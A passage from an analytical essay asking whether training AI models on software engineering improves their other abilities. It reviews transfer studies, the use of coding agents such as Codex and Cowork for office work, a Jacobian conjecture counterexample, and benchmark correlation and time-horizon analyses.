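| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving five tasks instead of one. Pooling the results gives much firmer evidence, with an average gain of 7 points and an interval from 3 to 11. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the gains on those four don't come from having practised the benchmark tasks. SWE-Marathon also requires building complete systems, which can take an agent up to ten hours, and nothing in the training was on that scale.

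Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of programming. The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the request said. On another task, the trained model had to write a file decompressor with no reference program to check against. It first wrote its own compressor so that it could test whether compressed files came back intact.

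Its other new habits were testing what was requested rather than what it had built, and keeping track of what it must not break. It also needed fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98. All of this is plausible, since training rewarded the model for meeting each requirement and penalized it for breaking old features. But the researchers looked for these habits mainly in tasks that the trained model newly solved, where it was bound to look more careful. They don't report how often it still made the old mistakes.

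If the explanation is right, it is good news for the coding-first labs, because checking every requirement is as useful in drafting a lease as in writing software. But many kinds of work besides coding could teach a model to check every requirement.

In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on simple exercises, such as finding a function from a description and adding a comment to it. The model improved by 25.4 points on fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 points on writing tests and 5.1 points on building software libraries, although it had practised none of these. Most of the exercises did not require running the project, which suggests that this kind of transfer doesn't need execution feedback.

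Some slightly different exercises, however, did not transfer well. One asked the model to find the cause of a bug and describe a fix in a message rather than in a file. Another had it write short standalone programs. Xie and colleagues concluded that the exercises have to involve searching a project and end in the same kind of output as the real tasks. If transfer between two software tasks can depend on where the model writes its plan, transfer to medicine seems unlikely. But their model learned by imitating successful runs from stronger models, and RL may teach more flexible skills.

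### From code to mathematics

The best evidence for that last possibility comes from Meta's *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used RL to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only on fixing bugs in real projects, then tested it on other subjects. Its score on MATH, the collection of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But the scoring accepted answers only in a fixed format, which the original model often ignored. When the researchers also accepted another common format, the original model scored 70.9%, and the gain from training shrank to 2.8 points. So nearly three quarters of the apparent improvement came from writing answers in the right format.

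The model improved more at predicting what a program would output, from 61.9% to 75.5%, but that task is close to coding. On MMLU, the broad set of examination questions, its score rose only from 86.5% to 86.8%.

Wei and colleagues compared the RL-trained model with a second copy that learned by imitation, from worked bug fixes mixed with general coding and conversation data. The second copy got worse on several tests, including MMLU, so RL seems to do less damage to a model's other abilities. This supports the labs' choice of RL, but since both copies trained on code, it doesn't show that code was the right subject to train on.

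In SWE-RL, a program calculated the reward by comparing the text of the model's change with the change the project's developers had accepted, and scoring the similarity from 0 to 1. This did not involve running any code either. A law firm that keeps its first drafts and final contracts could calculate a reward the same way.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains in mathematics. The model makes up its own exercises, each consisting of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, turning 5 into 13. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for each exercise it sets, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none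 do. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the model solves only occasionally.

This training raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points, from 27.5 to 38.4, and that of a coding version by 15.2, from 23.9 to 39.1. Six models that other teams had trained with RL on ordinary coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is not quite fair, because four of those six started from a version of Qwen that already followed instructions and scored 37.0 in mathematics, only slightly below where Zhao and colleagues' two models finished. The other two started from the same coding model that Absolute Zero used and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points gained from self-set exercises.

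Another team trained the same general model on 8,500 mathematics problems and gained 11.0 points, so Absolute Zero's coding exercises helped with mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. Absolute Zero's gains also grew with model size, from 7.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 22.8 points for one with 14 billion.

The subjects may simply be close, though. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeThinker, a system trained to trace what a program does, block by block, and write down the value of each variable. The reward counts only the blocks before the first mistake, so a lucky guess at the end earns nothing extra. In one example, the program adds up the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and doubles the total, giving 999,000. A model that learns to trace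 this program correctly is also practising arithmetic.

CodeThinker gained 5.33 points on mathematics tests without any training in mathematics. But before reinforcement learning began, it had learned from worked examples by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The improvement may come as much from that model's careful working as from practice with code.

Qwen's mathematics scores are also suspiciously easy to raise. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after RL with random rewards, or even with rewards for wrong answers. Other families of models benefited much less. An improvement in a Qwen model's mathematics after coding practice is therefore weak evidence that the code itself helped. When Zhao and colleagues tried their method on Llama 3.1,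 its mathematics score rose from 3.4 to 6.8, but another team's training on mathematics problems did hardly better, reaching 7.2.

### Experiments with a fair comparison

Most of these studies, including Surge AI's and CodeThinker, compare a model before and after coding practice. They can't show whether the coding itself mattered, because practice at almost anything might teach a model to follow answer formats or check its work. Wei and colleagues included a comparison group, but it also trained on code. Absolute Zero was compared with other teams' models, which had different training.

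Cheng and colleagues came close to the direct test of transfer, in which copies of one model train equally long on different subjects. They used RL to train six copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 examples from one subject: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, or simulation (working out what a program does without running it). Each run continued until progress levelled off. A seventh copy trained on all 18,000 examples.

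Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, especially on the easier tests. They improved little at logic, tables and simulation unless they practised them directly. Even practice at writing programs did little to help models predict what programs do. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, so practice in one subject was enough to bring out what it had learned about the others. It would have had to learn something new to solve logic puzzles.

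The copy that trained on every subject roughly matched the specialist in each one and sometimes beat it. It saw six times as many examples in total, but no more in any one subject. This fits Amodei's view that RL generalises when it is broad, and gives a lab little reason to start with a single subject. In a separate test, training only on harder mathematics problems improved mathematics but lowered a score on simple programming from 82.3% to 73.1%. A coding-first lab that focuses on the hardest engineering tasks may face a similar risk.

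Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested transfer to more distant subjects. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with identical settings, one on code, one on mathematics and one on other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. They then tested the copies on programming, mathematics and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

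In this experiment, code was the least useful of the three subjects for transfer. The copy trained on code got better at coding but significantly worse at the knowledge-intensive questions. Training on mathematics helped with coding more reliably than training on code helped with mathematics. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics and did not get noticeably worse at coding.

The copy that had trained on knowledge-intensive problems also did significantly worse on the knowledge tests. Since even practice in the subject didn't help with these tests, the failure of coding practice to help is only weak evidence against the coding-first labs. It would be a serious result for them if the tests were better.

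Some of the scores also seem to reflect formatting problems. Hu and colleagues tested 18 existing models as well, and one, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on finance, scored 1.28% on a set of medical questions, down from 3.26% before that training. The answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score far higher. Both versions probably gave answers that the scoring program could not read.

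Their results for Absolute Zero's models are erratic too. The version with 7 billion parameters lost 23.3 points outside coding, while the version with 14 billion gained 24.3. It's hard to believe that the same training hurt one model's general reasoning so much and helped the other's so much. Differences in how the models answered seem a likelier explanation.

The controlled studies don't support the labs' claims about far transfer, but they don't rule it out either. They used small or medium-sized models and short problems, whereas Warner and Kant expect general abilities to come from long engineering projects. Exam questions also depend heavily on facts, which programming practice cannot supply. None of the experiments tested whether coding practice made a model better at writing a report or negotiating a contract.

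### From office work to software

If software engineering is uniquely good training, then training on other work should improve coding less than training on coding improves other work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) measured the first effect in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, another study from Surge AI. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and documents, but no software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also improved on three tests of tool use, including a customer service test, where its score rose from 54.8% to 60.1%.

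It also worked differently. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. Its average change added 112 lines, down from 416, and it spent less time rereading the same information.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, offer an explanation for the same training run. They think long tasks of any kind require an agent to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep an accurate picture of the situation, remember the overall aim during detailed work, and check that it has finished. For example, an agent asked to cut a company's software spending could meet the budget by cancelling a cheap program that hardly anyone opens, without noticing that a more important program depends on it. This is the same mistake as breaking an old feature of a project while adding a new one.

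Examples of these habits appeared in both kinds of work. In an office task, the untrained model listed 44 books and declared a library catalogue complete. The trained model compared two versions of the records and confirmed that both had the same 347 authors before continuing. In a software task, the untrained model checked only that some relocated functions existed, while the trained model also searched for code that still used the old arrangement.

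Ritchie and colleagues call the link between long tasks and these habits a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. Before the RL, the model had imitated 3,000 successful runs by Kimi K2.6, a different model, and the researchers did not measure the effects of imitation and RL separately. Some of the office tasks used the command line, which software engineers also use. The reward gave some credit to weak attempts that used several tools and finished normally, so the model may simply have learned not to give up. The researchers did only one training run, and they did not train a copy of the model for equally long on anything else.

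Even so, the result weakens the case for treating code as special. Surge AI's researchers found nearly the same habits after office training as after coding training, so long, carefully graded tasks probably teach these habits whatever the subject. Programs also checked the final files from the office tasks, so verifiable rewards are possible outside software.

Coding-first labs could still argue that coding teaches these habits better, but these two studies don't show whether it does. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose 4.7 points after training on 1,700 coding tasks and 5.8 points after training on 363 office tasks, but the models were different, and the coding-trained one started at 60.1%, where further gains may be harder. More importantly, Mehta and colleagues tested their coding-trained Kimi only on the six coding benchmarks and not on Surge AI's office tasks, which would have been the more direct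 test of what Poolside and Reflection AI believe.

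## Models that write programs to do other work

Poolside's 2026 argument for coding agents does not depend on transfer, because a model can write a program to do reasoning that it has not learned to do itself. Researchers can test whether a model has become a better reasoner or relies on its programs by taking away the computer that runs them. Its improvement should remain if it reasons better and disappear if it relies on programs.

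### A puzzle solved in two ways

In a small version of the Countdown number game, the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once and any of the four operations of arithmetic. A model working in prose might notice that 8 × 3 is 24, but that leaves a 3 and an 8 unused. Adding all four numbers gives only 22. The solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), is hard to spot because its intermediate results are fractions.

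A short program can instead pick two of the numbers, replace them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, and repeat until one number is left. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives at most six results, since order matters in subtraction and division. The program therefore has up to 36 options at the first step, 18 at the second and 6 at the third, for a total of up to 3,888 sequences. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

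Writing this program did not make the model better at arithmetic, but the model had to foresee a rounding error and use exact fractions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a computer evaluates the solution as 23.99999999999999, so a program that checks for exactly 24 would report that no solution exists.

For larger puzzles, checking every sequence takes too long. Ten numbers allow up to 26 quadrillion sequences, and a program that checked a million a second would need about 800 years. The programmer has to find a faster method, such as trying combinations at random and stopping at the first that works, since large puzzles usually have many solutions.

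The idea of handing calculations to a program dates from 2022, when two groups, led by Luyu Gao and Wenhu Chen, developed program-aided prompting. The prompt contains a few problems with solutions written as short programs. The model then writes a program for a new problem, and the computer runs it to get the answer. The model still has to interpret the question, but the program does the calculations. Most of the early work was on mathematics and logic, which suit code well.

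### CodeAdapt

In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on language tasks as well. They tested whether an ordinary model that can run code could match a reasoning model, which has had extra RL to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

The CodeAdapt method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model writes a mixture of prose and Python, a computer runs the Python and returns the output, and the model continues for up to ten rounds. Its prompt also includes two worked examples that it produced itself. For each kind of task, the model attempts five practice problems six times each. Each of the three best attempts at a problem is then tested as the example for the other four problems, and the two examples that help most go into the prompt, so an attempt that reached the right answer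 by luck is unlikely to be chosen.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models from the same companies. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Task | Ordinary model, prose only | Reasoning model | Ordinary model with code, no examples | CodeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 50.3 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 39.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
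| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Naming very different words (Creativity) | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 57.8 | 46.9 | 70.2 |
| Countdown with ten numbers | 39.7 | 81.6 | 31.3 | 89.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 71.8 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 51.2 | 72.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

Ordinary models using CodeAdapt did better than reasoning models on six tasks, matched them on logic puzzles and did much worse on competition mathematics. Three of the four ordinary models scored higher overall than their reasoning counterparts. For example, DeepSeek V3 scored 67.2 with CodeAdapt, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 54.7. Setting up CodeAdapt cost less than $25 per model, compared with roughly $300,000 for the training that turned V3 into R1.

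Reasoning training gave uneven results on language. R1 did slightly worse than V3 at correcting typos (48.4 against 50.2) and at reading comprehension (51.3 against 55.1). But the Qwen reasoning model did much better than its non-reasoning counterpart at correcting typos (56.9 against 31.1).

Countdown is the clearest example of a program doing what a model can't. Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 5.3% of the puzzles in prose and all of them with CodeAdapt, using the same parameters. But models apparently also needed to see examples of good programs for the task. Without examples, the average Countdown score was lower with code than in prose, and so were all three scores on language tasks.

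The examples account for part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues gave V3 examples but no code, its average over the eight tasks rose from 44.7 to 50.1. Adding code raised it to 70.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 47.6 to 53.5 with examples, and to 68.0 with code added. Most of the average improvement in these two models came from code, but this was not true of every task. Gemini corrected typos better with examples alone (82.2) than with both examples and code (72.4), and most of its gain in naming different words came from the examples.

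The reasoning models got no such examples, which makes the main comparison somewhat unfair to them. One of the pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a "Lite" version of Gemini 2.5, was also poorly matched.

The language tasks on which code helped are also unusual, in that a program can check whether the answer follows a rule. In one Collie problem, the model has to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a specified word. A program can check the endings, and the model can rewrite any sentence that fails. The score depends on whether the paragraph meets the constraint, not on whether it is worth reading. Instruction following and constrained writing make up more than half of the problems in the study, so its overall averages are weighted towards language tasks with a checkable rule.

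The share of the work done in code varied with the task. In a sample of Gemini's attempts, code made up about 80% of the reasoning on logic puzzles, 20% on competition mathematics and 10% on naming words, and Gemini rarely used code for reading comprehension. A logic puzzle has a fixed set of possibilities to try, while a hard competition problem often needs an idea before there is anything to compute. On these hard problems, the reasoning models kept a 23-point lead.

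For a coding-first lab, the results are more encouraging about code than about specialising in it. Qwen 2.5 Coder, the only coding specialist of the four models, had the lowest overall score with CodeAdapt (53.4). It also started lowest and is an older model, so its score is weak evidence about specialists in general. But the general-purpose V3 gained slightly more from being able to run code than Qwen did. The experiment also compared code with prose, so it did not directly test Poolside's claim that agents that write programs do better than agents with a fixed set of tools.

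### Coding agents in the office

By the time that paper appeared, people who had never programmed were already using coding agents for other work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reports that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window where the user types text commands. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version with an ordinary chat window. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code.

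Cherny also told Nolan that Anthropic had planned to develop strong coding abilities first, because they make sophisticated tool use possible, and to test its products on technical customers before offering them to everyone else. That order is close to Poolside's, but Anthropic used a general-purpose model.

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from May. Business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4%, writing and presentations 16.4%, and software development 8.7%. Programmers mostly use Claude Code instead, so the software figure understates how much Anthropic's agents are used for coding. The automated system that assigned the categories had none for finance, marketing or human resources, which probably inflated the share for business operations.

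OpenAI's agent, Codex, also spread beyond developers. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers, a group growing over three times as fast as developers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its equivalent of Cowork, on 9 July. Within days the two products together had more than 8 million weekly users, according to a Chinese business report, 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

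The most detailed figures come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors. They used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at over eight hours of work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample was small, and the estimates cover the work users requested, which Codex may not have completed.

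Outside OpenAI, Codex use was still limited in June. In organisations that used OpenAI's products, 17.3% of users had tried Codex in the previous four weeks, and the average user in a legal job got only 1.9% of their AI output from it. Inside OpenAI, Codex use in the legal and recruiting teams rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring. That coincided with a company campaign of training sessions, so better models don't fully explain the rise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that use by non-developers had grown 137-fold, and points out that all the figures are OpenAI's own.

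None of this measures quality. That would take a different kind of study, such as one in which people judge finished freelance projects. Johnston and colleagues cite some research on results. In a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers saved time with an AI tool for email, meetings and writing, but there was little sign that the amount or mix of their work changed. That tool was an assistant, not a coding agent. A 2026 comparison of two products from the AI company Perplexity found that tasks took less time with the more autonomous one, but that isn't a measure of quality either.

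The figures also don't measure how often a program did the work. An agent asked for a slide deck may write a script to lay out the slides, but the wording comes from the same language ability that a chatbot uses. In one week in June, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of those with ChatGPT. Tool use here includes simple actions like opening a file. So the popularity of these products is good evidence that people outside software want agents that can act on a computer, but weaker evidence that the agents are useful because they write programs.

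### Where there is nothing to search

The limits are clearer in mathematics, because it is easier to tell what a program contributed. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described one limit in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, a research group. He said that writing code is natural for someone who wants a counterexample to an inequality, but that for a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold, an object in algebraic geometry, "there probably isn't any code you can write that will help you".

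The conjecture that n¹⁰ is greater than 2ⁿ for every whole number n above 1 holds up to n = 58 and fails at 59. A three-line program finds this at once, because the candidates form a list and each is quick to check. Litt's other example seems to lack both advantages. Someone has to work out what a promising candidate would look like, and checking it may then take a proof.

Litt gave other reasons for the difference. He guessed that there was much more training data on inequalities, and that such data was easier to generate. He also thought models were not very good at algebraic geometry.

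That last judgement was soon out of date. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry different from the one in Litt's example. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts this. By September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were resolving major open questions on their own.

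The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. Fable's map is a counterexample, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

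Anyone can check the counterexample with a few lines of code, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) counts 1,299 quantities that must all equal zero, while the map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

Tao also explains why the map works, using an idea that other mathematicians worked out after the fact. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics of the kind he uses split into three different linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product. Getting a counterexample requires restricting this multiplication map to a suitable three-dimensional slice. The problem's symmetries leave only three kinds of slice to try, and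 one of them works.

Once someone has the idea, a computer could help search three cases instead of far too many. Code may still have helped Fable, but Tao's calculation suggests that the hard part was deciding where to look, and a model that can do that has become better at mathematics as well as at programming.

### What a script leaves over

The same division appears in office work. Suppose a company asks an agent to match 1,200 invoices with its bank records. The agent writes a script that compares reference numbers and amounts, and the script matches 1,160 of the invoices. For most of the job, the only accounting the agent needs to know is what counts as a match.

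The other 40 cases would have taken a person the afternoon. Some have mistyped numbers, which a better script could catch. One supplier says it agreed a discount by telephone, but nobody wrote it down. Another delivered the wrong parts, but the company depends on that supplier and may prefer to pay anyway. A third is owed money the company doesn't have this month, so someone must persuade that supplier to wait. The script can list these last three cases but can't settle them, because the first needs a missing fact, the second a judgement and the third a negotiation.

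A model may handle such cases well, for example by asking the right person about the discount or writing a tactful letter to the supplier. But it would then be relying on general abilities that it must have gained from pre-training, from transfer or from practice at that kind of work.

It is hard to say how much office work resembles the 1,160 and how much resembles the 40. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) estimates that more than 40% of US labour, about 72 million people, works mainly with information. Information includes much more than data a program can process. According to McKinsey Global Institute research quoted in Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*, the average knowledge worker spends 28% of the week on email and nearly 20% looking for internal information or for colleagues who can help. A program can sort email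 and search files, but it is much less useful for deciding what to promise a customer or finding out something only a colleague knows.

By Anthropic's categories, software, infrastructure, data analysis and document processing make up about 26% of Cowork sessions, and all four suit programs well. Business operations, another 33%, are mixed, since they include both reconciling spreadsheets and writing checklists for new staff. As a rough guess, then, programs might do a good part of the work in between a quarter and three fifths of sessions. The share of all office work is probably lower, because people bring an agent the jobs they expect it to manage. Anthropic describes about half of Cowork's use as "the work around the work", and suggests that a lawyer might hand over formatting and filing to have more time for legal judgement.

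It is also unclear how much coding skill this work takes. The invoice script is perhaps 50 lines long, and models far weaker than today's could write it. Being a much better software engineer would not help the agent handle the supplier who agreed a discount by telephone. Coding skill would matter more if companies started asking agents for whole systems, such as one that matches every invoice as it arrives, handles new suppliers and keeps working when the bank changes its file format. The growth in day-long requests to Codex may be an early sign of that, although many of those requests are for software rather than other kinds of work.

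## Coding scores compared with other abilities

If learning to code makes a model more intelligent in general, the models that code best should also do best at other work. By and large they do. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, the median was 0.68. For pairs from the same category it was 0.79, only slightly higher. (A note on method on the same page gives these two figures the other way round, which is probably a slip.)

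A coding-first lab could cite these figures, but they would look much the same if labs had improved each skill separately.

### One factor behind many tests

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, which he attributed to a general factor he called *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology therefore refers to correlations between abilities. AI companies usually use the term to mean how many abilities a system has. Krakauer applies the psychologists' method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks, treating each model as a person taking the tests.

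The simplest version of the method is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Suppose there are only two tests, coding and science. An analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the correlation between the tests is r, the combination (coding + science)/√2 has a variance of 1 + r, and (coding − science)/√2 has a variance of 1 − r. With r = 0.68, the first combination accounts for 84% of the variation and the second for 16%. The models therefore differ mostly in their overall level, and less in whether they lean towards coding or science.

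With more tests, a computer looks for the weights that make the variance of the combined score c as large as possible:

$$c=\sum_j w_j z_j,\qquad \sum_j w_j^2=1$$

Here zⱼ is a model's rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is that test's weight. The computer then finds a second set of weights, at right angles to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation in scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model with a high value on it tends to score higher on all the benchmarks. Coding tests contributed to this component, but the largest weight, 0.30, went to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The coding tests Aider polyglot and SWE-bench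 Verified had weights of 0.29 and 0.23.

Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on the known tests would also have similar scores on the others, which probably makes the general factor look somewhat stronger than it is. Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model that it now calculates from 41 benchmarks. It uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. The median correlation between the index and individual benchmarks is 0.90, but for one benchmark it is only 0.46.

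### What remains without the general factor

Epoch's second component was barely larger than one would expect from random numbers, but it had a sensible interpretation. It had high positive weights on TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work (0.42), and on two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). It had negative weights on understanding video (−0.35), on visual physics puzzles (−0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems (−0.26). Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, including Opus 4 and two versions of Sonnet 3.5, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

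Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so its models are a natural place to look for transfer from coding to other abilities. They were better at acting on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would predict. Epoch takes this as a sign that generalisation across tasks has limits. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the method was certain to show some relative weakness and only its location is informative. When all the weights of the first component are positive, the second must have some negative weights, because the two sets of weights are at right angles.

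The weakness in mathematics did not last either. The most recent Claude model among those five was Opus 4, from 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's work on coding contributed to this or the company simply trained its models on more mathematics.

### Why correlation does not settle the matter

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, success at seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a lab that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and labs must improve each one individually, but they work on all of them because customers want them all.

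A little arithmetic shows how the contingent world can imitate the deep one. Suppose a model's coding score is R + a and its science score is R + b. R depends on how much computing power and data the lab used, and a and b are unrelated to R and to each other. Coding contributes nothing to science here. If a and b have the same variance, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

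Among models from many years, R varies a great deal. If its standard deviation is 2 and those of a and b are 1, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released in the same season with similar budgets, the standard deviation of R might be only 0.5, and the correlation falls to 0.2.

Epoch warns that some of its benchmarks cover models so far apart in ability, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, that almost any test would rank them in much the same order. Other benchmarks cover only models released since December 2024, and these are more likely to produce different rankings.

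Labs also train on many subjects at once. They spend heavily on specialised data, including RL environments for particular industries. Epoch considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness, but it isn't conclusive, because models might still generalise very well from such data. Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks they cannot have been trained on, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would qualify.

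If one ability determines performance in every field (the "deep" world), coding-first labs would be better off than if they had to train models for each new field separately (the "contingent" world). But training on mathematics or office work might raise that ability just as well as training on code, so a lab would need some other reason to start with software.

### Task length in different fields

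METR compares fields by how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In 2025, METR had found that the horizon for software and research tasks was doubling about every seven months, and possibly every four since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) asked whether software was exceptional, using existing scores from nine benchmarks and a formula of this kind:

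$$p=c+(1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, which matters only for multiple-choice questions. The slope β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6. At that slope and without guessing, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

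METR found that the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests and science questions, as well as in realistic software tasks and competitive programming. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with one doubling in about 20 months. METR found no field where progress had stalled.

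Coding was therefore level with mathematics and science. In early 2025, models that could do an hour's worth of a person's programming failed at clicking through programs that people use easily. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, so a lack of automatic checks doesn't explain that gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the poor results on the other test, WebArena, where models could read the structure of each page directly.

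The estimates are rough. Some of the human times are guesses, and some horizons are longer than any task in the benchmark. On GPQA, how long a question takes a person no longer predicted whether the best models would answer it correctly. METR also had to leave out most kinds of work. It notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is across work as a whole.

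METR has continued to measure software tasks. In May 2026, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that hard. For other fields, METR still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

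### Work that people have to judge

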